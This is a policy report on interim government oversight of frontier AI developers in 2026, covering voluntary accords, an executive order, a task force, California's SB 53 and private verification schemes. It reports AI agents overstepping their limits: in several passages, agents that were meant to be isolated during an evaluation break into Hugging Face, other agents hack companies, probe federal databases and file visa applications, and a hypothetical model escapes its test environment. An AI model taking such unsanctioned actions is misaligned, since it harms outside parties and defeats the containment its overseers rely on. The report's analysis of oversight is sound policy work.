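# Transitional Oversight of AI Developers While New Institutions Are Built

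## What transitional oversight is and why AI developers now face it

A transitional authority is a body that temporarily oversees others until a permanent institution takes over, one with a lasting legal mandate and its own budget and staff. Most of the experience with such bodies comes from governing territory. The Allied powers ran Germany and Japan after 1945 while new governments formed, and the United Nations administered Kosovo and East Timor from 1999. In 2026 governments face a similar task with frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most countries do not yet have a permanent regulator to oversee these companies.

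Transitional oversight differs from ordinary regulation, self-regulation and nationalisation. In ordinary regulation, a permanent agency applies mostly settled rules, with staff who know the industry. In self-regulation, companies set the standards and check their own compliance. In nationalisation, the state owns the firm and has the right to run it. A transitional authority leaves owners and managers in charge, demands answers from them on certain matters, and works from the start towards its own replacement. These arrangements overlap in practice. An overseer that has no legal powers and can only make requests is close to self-regulation with an outside observer.

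### The overseer's problem

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. A principal depends on an agent for work the agent understands better, and the two want somewhat different things. Patients and surgeons are in this position, as are shareholders and managers. Here the principal is the overseer, acting for the public, and the agent is the developer. The public wants useful systems that do no serious harm. The developer presumably wants that too, but it also wants to release before its rivals do.

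AI developers know things that their regulators don't, a gap called an information asymmetry. Some of this knowledge concerns facts, such as what a model can do and what internal tests found. Some concerns conduct, such as whether staff ran the tests they described or dropped a safeguard to meet a deadline. An established regulator narrows the gap with its own inspectors and years of comparable files. A new regulator lacks capacity, meaning the staff, skills, computing power, money and access it needs to use its powers, so for a while it must learn the subject from the companies it oversees.

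In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) write that the public relies on large developers for its understanding of the risks. They concede that this may be disturbing, and they expect it to last for the foreseeable future even if legislators pass strong rules and independent testing grows far beyond its present size. Such dependence can be the start of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

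A hypothetical case shows why the overseer cannot simply wait until it knows more. A developer reports that its next model once broke out of a test environment, that engineers have fixed the fault, and that release is a month away. The overseer has three people who could check the fix, but they would not finish until three months after the planned release. In this example, the delay would lose the public 100 units of benefit, releasing the model with the fault would do 10,000 units of harm, and the check would certainly find the fault if it remained. Delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fault remains is above 1 per cent (100 divided by 10,000). The developer puts that chance at 0.1 per cent and a sceptical outsider puts it at 5 per cent, so their estimates lead to opposite decisions.

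So the decision depends on a number that the developer is best placed to estimate, but the developer loses money if that number is high. If the overseer orders the delay and the fix was sound, people go without a useful product for three months, and the developer learns that candour leads to delays, so it may disclose less in its next report. If the overseer allows the release and the fix was not sound, the harm may be irreversible. The release also goes ahead if the overseer postpones the decision until better staff arrive.

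Middle courses, such as releasing to a small group of customers first, are attractive because they leave the next decision open. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice to governments that are unsure how AI will develop. It suggests investing in what many rival governance proposals all depend on, above all skilled people, because governments can do this now without closing off later choices.

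### The four tasks of a transition

Any move from no overseer to a permanent one involves the same four tasks. Before the transitional authority takes control, somebody has to plan and decide what it will demand in its first weeks and from whom. The authority has to find staff, even though many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. It has to revise its policy as it learns, without changing course whenever a company or a minister complains. Finally, it has to hand over its powers, files and staff to the permanent institution. A sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, can force this handover. The transitional authority may also keep some reserved powers for a time after giving up the rest.

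The order in which all this happens (called sequencing in the literature on reform) has received little attention in AI policy. Narayanan and colleagues analyzed five American proposals, one each from industry, civil society, academia, a state legislature and Congress. For each, they asked why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how. They left out when, because it rarely came up in the proposals.

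### Why trust is low

Governments might have had more time for these tasks if not for the events of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack.

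A developer usually knows more about its systems than its overseers do, but its own reports can still be late because it may not yet know that its systems caused an incident. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found that its own agents were the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

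By early October, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies, according to Hindustan Times in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) mentions attempts by AI agents to get into US federal databases. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case before the White House's new task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

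Corporate bad faith doesn't fully explain these events. Developers published accounts of several of them, and government testers had the same trouble. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people across ten of its own evaluation runs. Even if companies are honest, developers both see the safety problems and decide whether to escalate them, a concern for which the paper adopts the term "detection asymmetry". American officials seem dissatisfied with how developers have used that discretion. Stan reports that in October the leaders of the task force warned companies against "delayed notification".

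The gap may also be widening. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Purser has an interest in making this argument, but the July dates also suggest that the gap is widening.

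### Who oversees developers in December 2026

No US body has the permanent job of overseeing AI developers. Six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September, and a Super Intelligence Force has coordinated federal policy since October. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office, each of whom already runs another part of government. The Commerce Department also has a centre that tests advanced models, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until the autumn.

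The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates the department's enforcement work and largely targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. That work is different from overseeing how developers build AI. So far, binding rules for developers have come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several bills are before Congress, but members have not agreed on what a final law would contain.

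The European Union comes closest to having a permanent institution. Its AI Office has powers to enforce the AI Act of 2024, which singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses that risk. Providers of such models must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" or face fines. The detailed safety measures are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. The Office also buys some of its expertise from outside groups such as METR, which has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing whether a model might escape human control.

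The United Kingdom has a well-known testing body, the AI Security Institute, but very little law on general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen British instruments on the subject at the end of July. Only two had the force of law, and each covered a single sector. Their list of purpose-built AI bodies with enforcement powers includes none from Britain, so the institute can find a problem but cannot order a developer to fix it.

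How typical is this? Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions (nineteen countries or similar territories, plus the EU), chosen because none of them hosts a frontier developer. The United States and China are therefore absent. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and coded every relevant provision from the original text. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 101 instruments, which between them named 144 bodies with some role in governing AI:

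| Kind of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Created specifically for AI | 31 |
| Older body that later received a formal AI mandate | 84 |
| Older body whose work reaches AI without a formal mandate | 29 |

More than half of the 144 bodies are ministries and sector regulators, and nine are dedicated AI regulators. Of the 31 bodies that governments created or proposed for AI, four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

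The paper, a working draft, chose its jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, and it warns against generalising from them. The count covers only formal powers, not whether a body has the staff or budget to use them, and it misses any body that no instrument names. These limits make the exact proportions uncertain, but they weaken the main finding less. That finding is that states usually begin to oversee AI by giving the work to a body that already has other duties. The American task force, which is outside the sample, fits this pattern.

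Relying on existing regulators has its merits. Banks tend to follow their financial regulator's guidance on AI even when it isn't legally binding, because the regulator will raise the matter at the next inspection. But the regulator's existing mandate covers the banks that use a model, not the company that trained it. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

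### Overseeing the company or the model

A law that puts AI developers under oversight has to define what the overseer has authority over. The usual approach has been to regulate models, using the amount of computation spent on training to decide which ones are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead. Their main example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, which drew much of its strength from a new kind of training and from extra computation while it worked on an answer. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell under the bill's threshold.

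The threshold is also hard to measure. Legislators would have to specify whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and was restarted from an earlier point. A test based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid these counting problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

Their second argument is that some risks are not tied to any particular model. A company may guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such problems. The Hugging Face attack, a year after the paper, supports this argument. The danger arose from how a company ran an evaluation with hundreds of agents working together, and a rule that took effect only once a model was released would have come too late.

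The paper proposes using spending to determine which developers a law would cover. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The precedent is finance, where much American regulation applies to the institution because its products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies to the product, which changes little once it has left the factory. The paper leaves open what the covered companies would have to do. Their duties could range from regular disclosure to the continuous inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

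This approach suits an overseer with few staff. Officials without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the paper estimates that between five and ten American firms are at the frontier.

Companies might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and with so few firms involved, an attempt would be easy to spot. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small companies, which a spending threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for that case, though they think the largest developers would need special oversight even then. This gap matters more for a permanent regime than for an interim one, which has to start somewhere and can reasonably start with the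 companies furthest ahead. They also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model above the computing threshold would bring the whole company under oversight, and consider it a sensible intermediate step.

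## The case for voluntary commitments watched by a government task force

The United States has so far overseen frontier developers mainly through voluntary agreements. In 2026 the Trump administration invited developers to let officials test their models before release, got six technology companies to promise internal controls and outside audits, and formed the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on those promises. Supporters of this approach count it as an advantage that none of these steps needed a new law.

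### The argument for voluntary oversight

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He explained his approach on CNBC a few days before his appointment. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI with the arrival of flight: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." He said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired in Trump's first term, had likewise promoted both capital raising and investor protection. In his view, an overseer can help an industry grow and keep it safe without slowing it down first.

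Supporters can also argue that this approach is fast. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Congress has not passed a broad law on AI, but the president can instruct agencies that already have staff and legal powers. In June Trump gave officials two months to design a system for reviewing models, and they finished on time. Clayton argues that existing law covers much of the rest. If an AI product harms someone, consumer-protection and product-liability law already apply, and the Justice Department and other agencies can act.

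Officials also need to learn from the companies, and a company that expects a penalty for every admission will consult its lawyers before talking to the government. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue to keep the government informed at each step without holding developers back.

Lawmakers also risk writing a bad rule into law. California's vetoed bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Companies and officials can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, while a statute may outlast the technology it describes. SEC Chairman Atkins makes a similar argument about financial firms that use AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he promises that the commission will not "cement today's technology as the standard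 for tomorrow". The argument applies at least as well to the companies that train AI.

Competition with other countries is behind all this. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He thinks falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while leading would help the country deal with them. If he is right, a rule that delays American developers makes the country less safe as well as costing money.

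The view is most persuasive as a temporary plan. Companies try out controls and audits, officials see which of them work, and Congress then uses that evidence to legislate. The Accord's signatories accept that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill now before Congress, already contains many of the same principles. But the administration hasn't committed to legislation, and Trump has so far opposed regulation.

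Clayton's comparison with aviation and securities also helps his case less than he suggests. An airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers, and a company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts. Both industries support his claim that growth and safety can go together, but much of their safety comes from binding law.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

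Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after a postponement in May. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review of models that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
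2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

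Developers can decline at every stage. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences, permits or advance government clearance for new models.

Before Trump's AI order, the Commerce Department already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order added a threshold and let an intelligence agency decide who crosses it, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls a significant institutional choice.

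The order has gaps. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model for coverage. It also relies on agencies' existing funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

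### The framework the White House kept private

Officials completed the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders know about it largely from people familiar with the briefing and from press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings these accounts together.

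According to these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or the national security risk. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access.

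That last provision could matter a great deal because companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, and many earlier proposals for governing AI ignored this period. But a review just before launch would still have come too late for the July attack on Hugging Face, which partly involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, a one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set out its four layers of control:

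- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should stop models from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
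- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

Each layer of the design checks the one below, much as large companies check their accounts. The design covers more than the June order because it includes biological and chemical risks and applies during training. But the company appoints people at every layer, including the auditor, which raises a question about independence that a later section discusses.

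Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says their job is to review how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other failures, and to recommend better ways to respond, including by using existing government powers.

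The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter calls for dealing with threats from AI while avoiding regulation that would stifle innovation and competition. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that adopting the charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The leaders commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers, covering critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan reports that they also divided up the work, with Clayton and the national cyber director running a working group on the Accord and Michael building a system for companies to report incidents.

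On 3 December the task force met the signatories and turned parts of the Accord into dates. CNA (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed:

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls are in place |
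| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance (the companies "will aim" for this) |

These dates are tight, and all of them fall before the task force has to report. Clayton and his colleagues will therefore know, before they recommend a role for government, whether the companies hired auditors and held their board meetings. This is a strength because it gives officials more than promises to judge.

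The steps are in an odd order, though, because the companies hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may at first have no agreed standard to check against, and the board committees may then meet when the auditors have had only a few weeks to work. The first reviews can probably show whether each company has set up the right teams, but are unlikely to show whether the controls would stop a model from breaking into another company.

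### Whether a developer needs approval to release a model

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. A company can skip the voluntary review, or hand over a model for 30 days and then release it even if officials object. But the government can intervene after a release, as it did in June with two Anthropic models.

Claude Fable 5 was a publicly available model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both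 models for every customer to be sure of complying.

The government caused the suspension, although it hadn't formally ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department under its export control powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

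The reason for the directive is less certain, because most public information about it comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said that their letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied but objected that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, but the Commerce Department did lift the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

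The directive didn't contradict the June order. The order's ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. A developer therefore needs no permission to launch, but it has no assurance that it can stay on the market, even if it cooperates with the government. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

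Lawyers saw early on that a system like this might become less voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. TechTarget (2026) doubted that a company holding or seeking federal contracts could easily refuse. Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that developers might learn little about how officials had assessed their models and would have few ways to challenge the result. These are still predictions about how officials will behave, but the Fable case gives developers a reason to take them seriously.

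### Promises without legal force

A signatory that misses the December deadline breaks no law. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but critics reply that a moral duty is weak protection when a delay could cost a company billions. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023, and that models have become much more powerful in the three years since. Companies were already making safety promises when the recent series of break-ins to outside systems by AI agents occurred.

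Supporters answer that companies have reason to keep a promise to the government even without a statute. Clayton calls the government "the cop on the beat". When Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing, officials, he said, immediately told the company to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. A public promise might also have legal consequences, because the FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be taking a risk, particularly with the FTC's chairman on the task force. Nobody has yet tested this against the Accord.

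Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. A developer that expects to pay for a data breach has good reason to prevent one. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a much larger disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and compensation cannot undo the damage. Whether existing law is enough therefore depends a good deal on how bad one thinks the worst case could be. Clayton himself has moved some way towards compulsion, citing the visa case as a reason the task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

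### Secret standards and large companies

The decision to keep the August framework private drew criticism from groups that rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The secrecy makes it hard to disprove either the non-profit's view that the system is too weak or Thierer's view that it is too strong.

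There is good reason to keep some of the testing secret, because a hostile state could use public tests to work out which attacks the government knows how to detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the order lacks any requirement for unclassified summaries to Congress. She compares it with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies work from some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can later examine.

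Her objection seems right for most of the framework. Publishing the test questions could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how publishing the definition of a covered model or a developer's right of reply would. Secrecy also weakens the argument from learning, because outside researchers cannot tell officials that a threshold is wrong if they don't know what it is.

Smaller companies also complain that they had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, while a few large developers heard the framework in person. Semafor raised this problem on the day of the briefing. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This spares their makers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials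 most, although a voluntary American review could hardly have covered those anyway.

The administration could reply that it has to start with the handful of companies whose models are most capable. That justifies reviewing large companies first, but not letting them shape standards that others may later have to meet. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. Including more participants and publishing minutes would address part of the complaint from smaller firms without slowing the work much.

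### Companies that change their own promises

Voluntary promises also depend on companies still wanting to keep them. Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking safety seriously, used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

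Anthropic reasons, understandably, that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, it loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition fails in a close race, when a pause would matter most. No developer would have a significant lead, so if all of them adopted the condition, none would pause. David Sacks, who was Trump's first AI czar and whose council of science advisers is writing the risk study, told technology leaders in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He is right about the law, but a developer that slowed down alone would still lose customers and influence.

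A defender of the Accord could say that this is why government should bring the companies together. When six rivals make the same promise at the same time, each gives up less than it would by acting alone, and a task force can check that all of them follow through. This is probably the best reply, and it works for internal teams and auditors, which cost little compared with the revenue at stake. It doesn't yet work for pauses, because the Accord contains no promise to pause. If an auditor finds that a model is unsafe, a committee of the company's board must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the Accord lets the company decide whether to pause development in the meantime.

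## The case for building knowledge and verification before binding powers

Some people share the administration's reluctance to write rules early but have less faith in promises. They want governments to find out what frontier developers are doing, by legal compulsion where necessary, and to hire staff who can make sense of it. Detailed rules would come later, once officials know what to require. Winter and Bullock (2026), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, give the fullest defence of this view in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating for now while they build the capacity to regulate well if they ever have to. By "optionality" they mean having as many good choices as possible if that time comes.

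### Why prepare before knowing what to require

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
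3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee, to some degree, a technology this powerful that also has military uses.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments cannot wait until it exists.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, so their argument won't persuade a reader who thinks transformative AI is a century away. They would hold off on detailed rules because of the second assumption, but would still start work now because of the fourth.

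They have some sympathy with people who would leave AI to the market. They write that heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and AI with great military value would raise some of the same concerns. Even libertarians have a reason to want competent officials, because if government is going to step in eventually, an unprepared one may panic and impose rules that hurt companies without protecting anyone.

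Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution, which would forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe. No revolutionary technology could pass that test. A stronger argument for precaution is that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped, and that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes are enormous either way. Because they have no way to settle the matter, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That is weak evidence about AI, which by their own first assumption may be unlike almost anything before it.

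Winter and Bullock disagree with people who want regulators to forecast the dangers and legislate ahead of them, because they think governments forecast badly. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

The strategy is radical mainly in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on keeping their options open, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Such a measure is worth funding if success would bring benefits of more than 20 times its cost. A $200 million programme would therefore need to bring over $4 billion in benefits if it worked, which is tiny compared with the stakes of a new industrial revolution.

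This calculation assumes that a failed measure costs only money. But a reporting system would also do harm if it let a foreign state steal developers' secrets, and when the stakes are this high, a small chance of great harm matters as much as a small chance of great benefit. Winter and Bullock do warn governments against measures that could backfire, which limits the strategy more than the word "radical" suggests.

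### The measures

| Area | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make developers publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a federal agency, then have auditors check both |
| Whistleblowers | Protect staff who tell a designated agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Information sharing | Let companies share safety information without breaching antitrust law, and exchange test results with allies |
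| Flexible rules | Let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, and write rules that apply only after a stated trigger |
| Testing | Give the Commerce Department's testing centre a legal mandate and more money, and subsidise outside evaluators |
| Security | Write voluntary standards against the theft of models, and make them a condition of federal contracts |
| Hiring | Raise pay, hire faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
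| State laws | Leave them in force until a federal approach exists |

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would barely burden developers. They have a good example for reporting, a rule proposed by the Biden administration that would have required developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. About five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Companies that commented on the draft asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

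Flexible definitions involve more of a trade-off. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. An agency could have changed the definition much faster than legislators could have passed a new law. But legislators probably added the cost test to reassure small companies, which have less protection if officials can redefine who is covered. Voters also have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

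The advice on state laws is based on how rarely Congress legislates. Only 27 bills became law in 2023. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, states would have lost their power to regulate AI, and Congress would probably not have passed replacement rules for years.

### Private verifiers

The hiring measures may be the hardest to carry out because AI companies can pay many times what a government can. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one answer, which is to let private bodies do most of the checking. Ball gives three other reasons for this. Developers might capture a central regulator, but so might doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens, by lobbying it to hold the technology back. Congress underfunds even agencies whose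 work both parties support, such as the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. And overseers will probably need AI to do their work, but governments are slow to adopt new technology.

The scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission of agency heads and outside experts.
2. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
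3. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, meets its standards and submits to an audit every year.
4. A certified developer gains a "safe harbour" from certain lawsuits, and loses it if the body finds that it isn't complying.
5. The commission audits the private bodies in turn, and it can revoke a licence.

Developers who opt in gain the safe harbour. Tort law lets people sue someone who has wrongfully injured them or cost them money. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to rob a thousand people, the victims could sue the fraudster, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally don't pay for their customers' crimes. He also fears that without such protection, judges and juries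 with no expertise would set the first real standards for AI.

The protection covers only misuse by customers. A developer would remain liable if its model escaped from an internal system and harmed outsiders. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI evaluation, so a certificate would probably not have protected the company from claims over the attack.

The telephone comparison is imperfect because a telephone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while an AI developer can monitor use and train its model to refuse some requests. Ball lists monitoring among the safeguards he wants developers to adopt. Winter and Bullock also put more weight on lawsuits than he does. They consider liability one of the main deterrents to releasing harmful systems and want legislatures to improve it. Under Ball's scheme, victims of ordinary misuse would give up a claim in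 return for audits that might have prevented the harm, which is worthwhile only if the audits are good. Ball suggests weaker versions of the protection, such as ending it when damage exceeds $500 million, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

Even if private bodies did the verification, the government would still need to build its own capacity. As Winter and Bullock point out, somebody competent has to license the verifiers and notice when they do bad work.

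### Disclosure first in California

California has tried disclosure first. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law lets companies decide how to manage risks. Most of the leading developers already published such frameworks, so the main effect on them is to make publication mandatory.

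*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies disclose what they do, public bodies check their claims, and legislators use the results. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

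Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but identify three jobs it leaves unfinished. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for the possibility that AI takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly. They also warn that early decisions, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports officials examine first, will shape how the state manages risks for years. So even a disclosure law can entrench early mistakes, although mistakes about what to publish are probably easier to correct than mistakes about what to build.

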